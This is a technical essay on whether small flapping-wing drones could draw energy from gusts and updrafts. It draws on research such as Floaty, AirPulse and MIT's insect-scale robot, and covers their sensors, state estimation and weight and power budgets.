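The most severe gust cited in *A wind-tunnel gust generator for soaring birds and small UAVs* comes from a simulation of the air around a block-shaped building. A flier passing 1 metre above the roof at 5 metres a second met a 5-metre-a-second change in airspeed within 0.25 seconds. The imaginary drone would beat its wings five or six times in that period, so the wind would change by about 0.9 metres a second per beat. Judging by its acceleration on its gimbal, BH-Fly could bank 30 degrees and stop in about 0.11 seconds, so a drone like it would have time to respond.

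If the gust came from ahead, the drone's airspeed would jump from 5 to 10 metres a second. The extra kinetic energy is 37.5 joules per kilogram, enough to climb 3.8 metres if none were lost. But drag grows with the square of airspeed, and a drone that kept its wings at the same angle would slow back to 5 metres a second in about one second. The drone would have to pull up almost immediately to use the extra energy to climb. The same gust from behind would leave the drone with no airspeed, and a gliding drone would drop.

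Smaller gusts pass too quickly for the drone to use. In a wind of 4.5 metres a second, an eddy 9 centimetres wide, the length of one wing, passes in 20 milliseconds, less than half a wingbeat. Such eddies are widespread. Probes on a mast above a moving car measured the wind's vertical angle, which commonly varied by 10 to 15 degrees, even over cleared farmland. At 4.5 metres a second, wind tilted by 15 degrees rises or falls at about 1.2 metres a second. An updraft of that speed would be useful if it lasted.

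Experiments on animals about the size of these drones have mostly found that unsteady air makes flight harder. According to *Turbulence causes kinematic and behavioural adjustments in a flapping flier*, wild orchid bees extended their legs in turbulent air and produced 30 percent more power. Ruby-throated hummingbirds in a wind tunnel held their position by adjusting their bodies and tails and increasing their stroke amplitude, which increased their drag. Hawkmoths rolled and yawed while feeding behind upright cylinders, which shed regular vortices.

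*Biomechanics and biomimetics in insect-inspired flight systems* describes a computer model of a bumblebee in which turbulence made the aerodynamic forces fluctuate more but did not significantly change the average aerodynamic power. The model bee was tethered, so it did not have to steady itself. Free-flying bees do, and this probably accounts for much of the extra power they use in turbulence. A drone's controller could reduce the power needed for steadying by letting the drone drift or tilt when that does no harm. The drone would then use less energy than if it fought the gust, but it might still use more than in still air.

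Some insects do gain from moving air. Monarch butterflies soar in thermals on migration, on wings that are very large for their weight.

### Floaty

Floaty, a 340-gram robot from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has neither propellers nor flapping wings. *Embodied Intelligence for Sustainable Flight* (Elmkaiel, Schmitt and Muehlebach, 2025; preprint of a paper published in *npj Robotics* in 2026) describes its flights above a vertical wind tunnel, where it floats on air rising at 8 to 11 metres a second and steers by turning four flaps.

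The air pushes on each flap with a force of ½ρCAv², where ρ is the air's density, C the drag coefficient, A the flap's area and v the component of the air's velocity perpendicular to the flap's surface. Turning a flap edge-on to the flow reduces this force. Floaty rises by turning all four flaps flatter. It rolls or pitches by opening two neighbouring flaps and closing the other two, and yaws by opening one pair of opposite flaps and closing the other pair.

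With flat flaps, the design was unstable in roll. Viewed along the roll axis, the flaps formed an upside-down V, so when the robot tilted slightly, the air tipped it further. The model predicted that any tilt would nearly triple every tenth of a second. Elmkaiel and colleagues bent one side of each flap by 42.5 degrees and lowered the centre of mass to 7 centimetres below the flaps. In the new design, a tilted robot should swing back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, with each swing less than half the size of the one before.

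They confirmed this in flight by testing Floaty with two controllers, one responding to tilt with a strength of 0.15 and the other with 0.20. The robot's measured tendency to return upright was 48.5 with the weaker controller and 60 with the stronger one. The extra 0.05 added 11.5, so a strength of 0.20 accounts for 46 of the 60, and the body supplies the remaining 14. (The preprint gives 16, but its own numbers yield 14.) Either value means that the robot tends to right itself without control.

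Floaty still needed a controller to stay above the fans. Five motion-capture cameras tracked it, and a radio link sent its position about 40 milliseconds late, so the controller used a model of the robot to predict where it had moved since. During a 30-second hover, it stayed inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. It also recovered when pushed with a stick and kept flying when a fan blew across the updraft at up to 4 metres a second.

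Two small batteries lasted about 33 minutes, supplying an average of 3.4 watts, or 10 watts per kilogram. Quadcopters typically need 100 to 250 watts per kilogram to hover, and Elmkaiel and colleagues give a figure of up to 500 watts per kilogram for flapping-wing robots. But the batteries only moved the flaps and ran the electronics. The tunnel's fans supplied about another 33 watts, which is what the energy equation gives for a 340-gram robot in air rising at 10 metres a second.

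The team also flew two quadcopters for comparison. A 950-gram one used 145 watts per kilogram in still air and 68 in an updraft of about 10 metres a second, a saving of 53 percent. The other, a 27-gram Crazyflie, is much closer in size to a hummingbird. It used about 296 watts per kilogram in still air, was hard to control in the updraft even at reduced speeds, and saved no significant amount of power. The researchers did not report a test in the gentler updrafts of 1 or 2 metres a second that a small drone would meet more often outdoors.

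Making Floaty smaller would help with some of this. Elmkaiel and colleagues calculate that it would then be more agile for its size, and that the updraft it needs is proportional to the square root of its mass per unit of area. The imaginary drone is light, but it also has small wings. If it spread them flat as drag plates, it would need air rising at about 7 metres a second, which is more than a strong thermal provides and four times what it would need to glide. Floaty's method suits factory chimneys, where gases rise at 10 to 20 metres a second. Outdoors, where most wind is horizontal, the robot would drift away.

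### Shaping the air for the test

The tunnel itself can affect the results. Floaty's has seven fans, and running them all at the same speed produces an uneven flow. Elmkaiel and Muehlebach (2026), in *Shaping Wind-Tunnel Airflow for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Online Learning*, taught the tunnel to correct itself. They moved a 20-centimetre plate on a force sensor over the fans, took 1,000 readings, and used a statistical method to estimate the force at 317 fixed points. The program then compared this map with the desired one and updated the fan speeds:

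new speeds = old speeds + λ × M × error

The matrix M converts errors in the map into changes in fan speed, and λ, which shrinks with every round, sets the size of the step. M comes from a very simple physical model in which each outer fan produces a smooth bump of air above it. The model ignores turbulence and most of the ways the fans affect one another, yet six or seven rounds of about 20 seconds each were enough. The real measurements in each round corrected for the model's mistakes, so the model only had to get the direction of the changes roughly right, whereas a purely offline model would have had to be much more accurate.

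For Floaty, the researchers aimed for a bowl-shaped flow, slower in the middle than at the edges. Their target speed works out at about 9 metres a second in the centre and 11 metres a second 20 centimetres away. When the robot drifts to one side, the faster air lifts its outer edge and tips it back towards the middle. With this flow, the robot's average position error fell by 50 percent and its attitude error by 20 percent.

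The improvement was large, even though the robot itself had not changed. Tailoring the updraft makes indoor tests more repeatable, but good hovering in those tests is weak evidence of how well the robot would hover beside a building, where the fastest air may be on the wrong side.

### How kestrels stay still

Kestrels can hang in natural updrafts while holding remarkably still. RMIT University in Australia reported in *Steady flight of kestrels could help aerial safety soar* that a wind-hovering nankeen kestrel's head moved less than 5 millimetres. In *Steady as they hover*, Martinez Groves-Raines, Yi and colleagues (2024) tracked two of these birds in smooth flow. Bending and straightening the wings to change their sweep played a large part in control, and the birds moved their wings and tails together to balance the forces. The two birds flew somewhat differently, so there seems to be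 more than one good way to hover steadily.

RMIT's *Robotic bird helps uncover the mysteries of flight turbulence* (June 2026) describes a robot kestrel that the researchers built to measure how each movement contributes to steadiness. They used a robot because a live kestrel cannot carry a force sensor at its centre or repeat one movement while holding everything else still. According to Popular Science's *Tiny Australian falcons may help aircraft withstand worsening turbulence*, the tests focused on how wing extension and tail spread affect forces and stability, and extending both together increased lift.

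*Bridging the gap*, a 2026 review by Penn, Watkins and colleagues from the same collaboration, attributes birds' steadiness to a combination of flexible feathers, rich sensing, active control and ways of keeping airflow attached to the wing. Engineers have tried similar methods on small drones, but mostly one at a time and at an early stage.

A flapping-wing drone has few of these options. A tailless one can't balance its wings with a tail, though BH-Fly's movable abdomen might partly do so. The kestrel also doesn't flap while it hangs in place, so its tail and wing adjustments are small corrections to a steady glide. A hovering drone corrects itself by changing a wingstroke that already uses most of its power.

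### From sailplanes to hummingbird size

Drones soared autonomously years before Floaty. In 2022, Mohamed and colleagues cited many autonomous flights in thermals, all by drones resembling high-performance sailplanes. These drones often detected a thermal by its effect on their wings. If one wing rises without a command, the air on that side is probably rising faster, so the controller turns towards it. Some gliders learned their turning rules through reinforcement learning. Another used both thermals and solar panels to stay up for more than 26 hours. Controllers had also learned to exploit wind gradients, but only in simulators.

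Most of these drones had wingspans of more than 1.5 metres. A smaller one would gain as much energy per kilogram from the same updraft, because that gain depends only on how fast the air is rising. Small size also helps with turning. Banked at 30 degrees, the drone that glides at 5 metres a second would sink at 1.5 metres a second and circle in a space about 10 metres across, so it could use narrow thermals that a large glider would overshoot.

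Finding the thermal would be harder. Suppose the air rises at 2 metres a second in the centre and the updraft fades steadily to nothing 5 metres out. The speed of the rising air would differ by 0.8 metres a second across a 2-metre wingspan, but by only 0.08 across 20 centimetres. A large wing averages out small eddies, but on a small wing they would easily mask that difference. Flow sensors might help. Mohamed and colleagues expect sensitivity to turbulence to set a practical lower limit on the size of soaring robots, though they do not say what that limit is.

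Air resistance also becomes less favourable. Floaty operates at a Reynolds number of about 200,000, while *Hovering hummingbird wing aerodynamics during the annual cycle* gives 5,000 to 30,000 for hummingbirds. The drag on Floaty's flat plates hardly changes with Reynolds number, but the difference matters a lot for a glider. If the imaginary drone's lift-to-drag ratio fell from 4 to 3, its sink rate would rise from 1.8 to about 2.4 metres a second.

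Small fliers also have less to gain from air currents. Larger birds soar more, probably because flapping takes disproportionately more power at their size. But a hummingbird-sized drone's wings and motors are much less efficient than a hummingbird's wings and muscles, so any lift from the wind saves the drone more of its stored energy.

### Measuring a net saving

A convincing test would fly the same flapping-wing drone on the same task in three conditions: in still air with an ordinary controller, in an updraft with that controller, and in the updraft with a controller designed to use it. Comparing the first two flights would show the effect of the rising air, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the new controller. The updraft should rise at 1 to 2 metres a second, and some flights should include downdrafts of the same strength.

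The researchers would have to measure power at the battery, so that the total includes the computer, the sensors and steering. Extra equipment also adds weight, and for given wings, flight power grows roughly as mass to the power of 1.5. A 1-gram wind sensor on a 20-gram drone would therefore raise flight power by nearly 8 percent for the whole flight, even when there is no useful wind.

The drone also uses energy flying to and from an updraft. If it uses 4 watts when flapping and 1 watt when gliding, and needs 10 seconds to reach an updraft and 10 to return, the detour uses 80 joules. Gliding saves 3 joules a second, so the drone has to stay in the updraft for about 27 seconds before it saves any energy overall.

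A gust generator that repeats the same disturbance would let researchers compare controllers fairly. The drone should finish each run at the same height and speed as it started, or the experimenters should correct for the difference. A 20-gram drone that ends up 1 metre lower has used about 0.2 joules of potential energy, which could easily be mistaken for energy taken from the gust.

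## Can the sensors, computer and battery fit on board?

The sensors and computer needed for basic flight fit easily. MIT's 1.29-gram robot of November 2026 carries both in a package weighing about a quarter of a gram. Motors and batteries are harder to fit, because they make up much of a small drone's weight and the motors use nearly all its power. A drone that exploits the wind must also sense the air around it, but researchers have mostly tested sensors for this on larger aircraft or on a bench.

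### Feeling the air through the wings

Most small drones carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rate of turn. An IMU detects a gust only after the gust has moved the drone's body. Insects can respond sooner because their wings contain strain sensors called campaniform sensilla. Each is a tiny dome in the hard outer layer of the wing, with a nerve cell underneath. When the air bends the wing, the surface around the dome stretches or compresses, which deforms the dome and makes the nerve cell fire.

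In *Wing-strain-based flight control of flapping-wing drones through reinforcement learning* (2024), Taewi Kim and colleagues gave a flapping-wing drone a similar sense by putting strain sensors on its wings. They found that they could determine the drone's attitude and the wind's speed and direction from the signals. A controller then learned by trial and error to fly from these signals, without an accelerometer or gyroscope. In early tests the drone could move in only one or two ways, but later it held its position and followed a path in wind. This approach is attractive for a drone meant to use air currents because the same sensors measure its motion and the wind.

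Strain sensors can also be very light. Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram (2026), in *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages*, built them into a flapping robot that weighs 128 milligrams. The sensors are pieces of plastic film, 12 micrometres thick, that produce an electric charge when they bend. One piece sits on the actuator that sweeps the wings and another on the flexible hinge that lets a wing flip. Judging by its area and the density of the plastic, the larger piece weighs about half a milligram.

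Compared with high-speed video, the sensors measured the size of the sweep to within 0.44 degrees and the size of the flip to within 2.44 degrees at the most relevant beat rates. They were less accurate at following the flip from moment to moment, with a typical error of 8.2 degrees. This was mostly because the signal lagged behind the wing, and correcting for the lag reduced the error to 4.4 degrees.

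A sensor in the hinge would let the controller detect when a changing load or a worn hinge alters the wing's flip. But the robot was tested only on a bench, and the sensors' amplifiers were on separate circuit boards. Hedrick and colleagues expect that engineers could easily make these circuits small enough for the robot to carry. The sensors measure the wing's angles, not the force on it, so a controller would need a model to estimate the force from the air.

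### A probe like a narwhal's tusk

Pressure probes mounted ahead of a wing can detect a gust before it reaches the wing. Xie, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Narwhal-Inspired Sensing-to-Control Framework for Small Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, fitted a model aeroplane with two probes that stick out 30 centimetres ahead of its 1.2-metre wing. At 10 metres a second, that gives 30 milliseconds of warning. Each probe has five holes, and a neural network converts the pressures into airspeed and the two angles at which the air arrives. Seven more sensors measure the pressure on the right wing.

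A second network predicts the forces and torques on the aircraft in the form

y = A(o) + B(o)u

where y contains the three forces and three torques, o the sensor readings, and u the deflections of the four control surfaces. A(o) is the effect of the air with the surfaces in neutral, and B(o) gives the effect of moving each surface. The formula makes the added force proportional to the deflection, which is roughly true for small deflections. Training also applies a penalty when the left and right flaperons, the movable surfaces on the wings, have unequal effects.

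Without that penalty, the left flaperon appeared to affect lift 3.8 times as strongly as the right one. All the wing sensors were on the right wing, so moving the right flaperon also changed their pressure readings. The network learned to predict much of that flaperon's lift from those readings instead of from the command. A controller using that network would have moved the two flaperons by the wrong amounts.

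Adding the wing sensors reduced the error in the predicted forces by 25 to 30 percent. The physical constraints helped less. At 10 metres a second, a speed used in training, an ordinary network had an error of 0.442 and the constrained one 0.522, on a scale that combines forces and torques. At 14 metres a second, outside the training range, the errors were 0.637 and 0.592. The ordinary network's error therefore grew by 44 percent and the constrained network's by 13 percent. (The paper gives 12 percent because it divides by the later error.) At the faster speed, the constrained network's error was only 7 percent lower than the ordinary network's.

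But its commands were much steadier. At 14 metres a second, successive right-flaperon commands differed by less than half as much as they did without the symmetry penalty. Xie and colleagues ran all these tests with the aircraft mounted in a wind tunnel, and they leave free flight to future work.

A flapping-wing drone could not carry these probes. A steel tube the size of one probe's casing weighs about 17 grams, nearly as much as the whole imaginary drone. The pressures would also be much lower. Air moving at 10 metres a second produces a pressure of 60 pascals when it stops against a probe, but a 2-metre-a-second gust produces only 2.4. Sensors on the wing would have a stronger signal than a probe on the body, because a flapping wing moves much faster than that gust. The imaginary drone's lift corresponds to an average pressure difference of about 36 pascals across each wing.

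B would also need the phase of the wingbeat as an input, because a small change to the stroke has a different effect in the middle of a sweep than at the end. The network would need a history of recent readings, which Xie and colleagues plan to add even for their aeroplane. The compact computer they used, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, draws at least 7 watts, while the entire imaginary drone would draw about 4 watts.

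### Removing the shake

The next step is state estimation, or working out the drone's position, speed and attitude from noisy sensor readings. This is difficult because flapping shakes the IMU along with the body. Averaging the readings over the last wingbeat removes the shake, but the result describes the drone as it was half a beat earlier. For the imaginary drone, the delay would be about 23 milliseconds. BH-Fly, rolling at its peak rate, would turn about 46 degrees in that time.

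In *Periodic Proprioceptive Stimuli Learning and Internal Model Development* (2025), Qian, Xing and colleagues avoid most of this delay by learning the pattern of the shake and subtracting it. Their program finds the wingbeat frequency from recent acceleration and turning rates, then tracks where the wings are in their cycle. It groups past readings by their position in the cycle and fits a smooth, repeating curve through 16 representative points. The program uses this curve to predict the current shake, subtracts the prediction from the new reading, and passes the rest to a standard estimator. It can also add the shake back later to recover the body's true attitude within the beat.

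The researchers tested the method in outdoor flights, with winds above 5 metres a second, on a bird-like robot that weighs 1.1 kilograms, spans 1.7 metres and flaps about five times a second. The cleaned signals closely followed an average of the readings before and after each moment, which can be calculated only after the flight. But when a sudden side wind rolled the robot, the learned pattern no longer fitted, and the cleaned roll signal became rough. This is a serious weakness for a drone designed to use gusts, although a sudden mismatch between the expected and measured shake might serve as a gust detector.

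Qian and colleagues ran the program on a Jetson Orin NX, which is also far too power-hungry for a 20-gram drone. A simpler version of the idea already runs on a much smaller processor. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control*, use it on AirPulse, their butterfly robot, whose body pitches by nearly 70 degrees during each wingbeat. The program describes the measured pitch as

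pitch(t) = a sin(ωt) + b cos(ωt) + c

where ω is the angular frequency of the wingbeat. It keeps updating a, b and c from new readings, and gives the controller only c, the slowly changing part. This takes very little computing. However, a single sine wave cannot reproduce a shake with sharp peaks, which the longer series of waves in Qian and colleagues' method can follow more closely.

### MIT's robot

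*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026), a preprint by Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, describes a 244-milligram package of sensors, processor, circuit boards and smaller parts for MIT's robot. The IMU weighs 14 milligrams and the processor 7. A 13-milligram sensor measures height by timing reflected light, and a 90-milligram optical flow sensor measures sideways speed from the movement of the ground in its images. The package uses at most 120 milliwatts, while the artificial muscles that drive the wings use 2.04 watts. *Science Robotics* published the paper, as Vazquez (2026) reports in *Robot volador posado en una flor*.

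The robot calculates its attitude, then its height, then its sideways motion, using the results of each step in the next. Its controller runs 480 times a second and its wings beat 330 times a second, so the controller can make only one or two adjustments per beat. At the same rate, the imaginary drone's controller would make about 22 adjustments per beat, enough to change the force within a stroke.

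Controlled by its own sensors and processor, the robot hovered for 10 seconds at a height of 7.5 centimetres. Its typical position error was 2.2 centimetres sideways and 0.3 centimetres in height. In a second test, lasting 7 seconds, it moved between two points 30 centimetres apart. A wire supplied power in both tests.

In the preprint's sunflower flights, the robot used its own sensors, but an external computer ran the controller and a person steered with a joystick. The longest of these flights covered 1.2 metres in 30 seconds. But Zewe introduces the robot as one with onboard sensors and computation that can land on a sunflower. Moving the controller onto the robot had little effect on accuracy in other tests, but replacing the motion-capture cameras with onboard sensors raised the position error in a hover by 65 percent.

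Much of that error comes from drift. The optical flow sensor measures speed, so the robot has to add up its estimated movements to find its position, and small errors accumulate. The sensor also measures speed over the ground, not through the air. The robot could use a physical model to infer wind from how far it has to lean to stay in place, but only after the wind had started pushing it.

Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a battery and the electronics to power the muscles would add 1 to 1.5 grams. The complete robot would then weigh about 2.3 to 2.8 grams, but its four wing modules can lift only about 2.4 grams in total, so the researchers would have to make it 15 to 35 percent larger. Batteries are such a problem at this size because the robot uses so much power. When it hovers, its muscles use nearly 1,600 watts per kilogram of robot, about seven times as much as AirPulse.

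### AirPulse

AirPulse carries its battery, sensors and computer on board and flies without a tether. Its processor runs the controller 100 times a second, or about 31 times per wingbeat, since the wings beat only 3.25 times a second. A separate small servo, a motor that moves an arm to a commanded angle, drives the pair of wings on each side.

These two servos do all the steering. In some flights, the controller moved the middle of the strokes up or down. In others, it made the downstroke faster or slower than the upstroke. At a moderate setting, the downstroke takes 37 percent of the beat and the upstroke 63, while the beat rate stays the same. The same change on both sides pitches the robot, and opposite changes turn it.

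Before choosing these methods, Gu and colleagues measured the forces and torques from 40 wingbeats at each setting. Changing the size or rate of the strokes had much less effect on pitch. The measurements combine the effects of air, bending and wing inertia, so the team didn't need an aerodynamic formula, but the results apply only to this robot under the tested conditions.

In indoor flights, AirPulse followed commands to climb and turn, using an average of 5.9 to 6 watts. The robot weighs about 26 grams with its battery and 24 without, so the battery weighs about 2 grams. If the battery stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a small lithium-polymer battery, it would last about three minutes at that power.

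The title of an earlier version of the paper described the flight as autonomous. The new title is more precise, since the onboard controller regulates pitch and heading but not position. AirPulse also has no sensor for the surrounding airflow.

AirPulse's large wings could be useful in rising air. When the researchers held the wings still in a wind of 3 metres a second, the wings produced up to 0.292 newtons of lift, more than the robot's weight of 0.26 newtons. The imaginary drone has at most about a tenth of AirPulse's wing area on each side, so it would have to fly much faster to glide. But AirPulse's wings make up 38 percent of its weight, and their 60-centimetre span means it would fit through fewer gaps than the smaller drone.

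### A budget for 20 grams

Published figures give a rough weight budget for the imaginary drone. AirPulse's two servos weigh 4.6 grams each. Subtracting the servos, wings and battery from its total weight leaves about 4.9 grams for the body, circuit board and radio receiver. If the imaginary drone used parts of the same weight with its own smaller wings, about a quarter of its weight would be left for the battery.

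| Part | Mass | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0.6 g | none | assumed, at 0.3 g each |
| Motors | 9.2 g | 4 to 10 W | mass of AirPulse's servos; power assumed at 200 to 500 W per kg of drone |
| Body, electronics and receiver | 4.9 g | about 0.1 W | mass from AirPulse; power from MIT's flight package |
| Battery | 5.3 g | supplies the rest | what remains of 20 g |

At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would store about 2,900 joules, enough for about 12 minutes at 4 watts or 5 minutes at 10 watts. The 10-watt figure for flapping-wing robots comes from the Floaty researchers. BH-Fly hovered for just over five minutes, which suggests that 12 minutes is optimistic.

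The motors are this drone's limiting factor. They make up almost half its weight and use nearly all its power, so they largely determine how large a battery it needs. Halving their weight would let the drone carry almost twice as much battery. Replacing a flight package like MIT's with the same weight of battery would extend the flight by only about 8 percent, even if the drone could fly without the package.

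The budget may also underestimate the weight of the motors. AirPulse's servos sweep the wings through about 90 degrees at 3.25 beats a second. The imaginary drone's wings sweep through 160 degrees at 22 beats a second, so they move about 12 times as fast. That would require a different kind of motor, and a servo's weight is only a guide to that motor's weight.

The available parts limit how far an existing drone can be shrunk. Gu and colleagues began with a 50-gram prototype and tried to reduce its length by 30 percent. If every part had shrunk in proportion, the new robot would have weighed about 17 grams. It weighed 26 grams because the servos, circuit board and battery came only in certain sizes. Gu and colleagues call this a "component-level scaling floor" and expect that lighter robots will need new motor and battery technology.

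Wind sensors would fit this budget if they worked like Hedrick and colleagues' films and had small amplifiers. If the sensors used 0.1 watts and a gentle updraft saved the drone 0.8 watts, which is an optimistic figure, they would save as much energy as they used by helping the drone spend an extra eighth of its flight in rising air.

### Does the physics add to the computing?

A physics-informed controller can need less computing in flight than an ordinary learned one, depending on how the physics is built in. A penalty for breaking an equation applies only during training. In flight, the drone's processor does the same number of multiplications and additions as it would for a network trained without the penalty.

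That work is manageable if the network is small. Suppose it has 5,000 adjustable values, each taking 10 clock cycles to process. AirPulse's processor, which runs at 240 million cycles a second, would need about 0.2 milliseconds per update. A controller that runs 480 times a second has about 2.1 milliseconds for each update. The values would take up about 20 kilobytes, a tiny part of the processor's memory. The controller that flew a quadcopter through a forest was also a small network, even though it had to process images.

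Building a physical relationship into the network can reduce computation. In Xie and colleagues' formula, force is proportional to deflection, so their controller finds all four deflections by solving one small set of linear equations. A network without this structure can predict the force from a command, but the controller would have to search for the command that produces the force it needs. If the search needed 50 predictions at 0.2 milliseconds each, it would take 10 milliseconds, nearly five times the available time. Sharvit and colleagues avoided this search by training a second network to give the command directly.

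MIT's robot also reduces computation by estimating its state in steps instead of estimating all the quantities together, so its two motion filters multiply only two-by-two matrices. The low-level controller uses about a quarter of one processor core, and a second core is free.

Other uses of physics add computation. A residual model runs a formula as well as a network, although the formula usually takes little computation. A network that guarantees left-right symmetry by subtracting a mirrored prediction has to run twice. Planning ahead with a physical model takes much more computation, so MIT's 2025 controller did it before the flight.

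A drone that uses the wind would probably have to do some planning in flight. Hsiao and colleagues think their robot's processor could also run a route planner once or twice a second, which might be fast enough to steer towards an updraft beside a building. The fast controller would have to respond to a gust over the roof, because the gust arrives too quickly for a planner.
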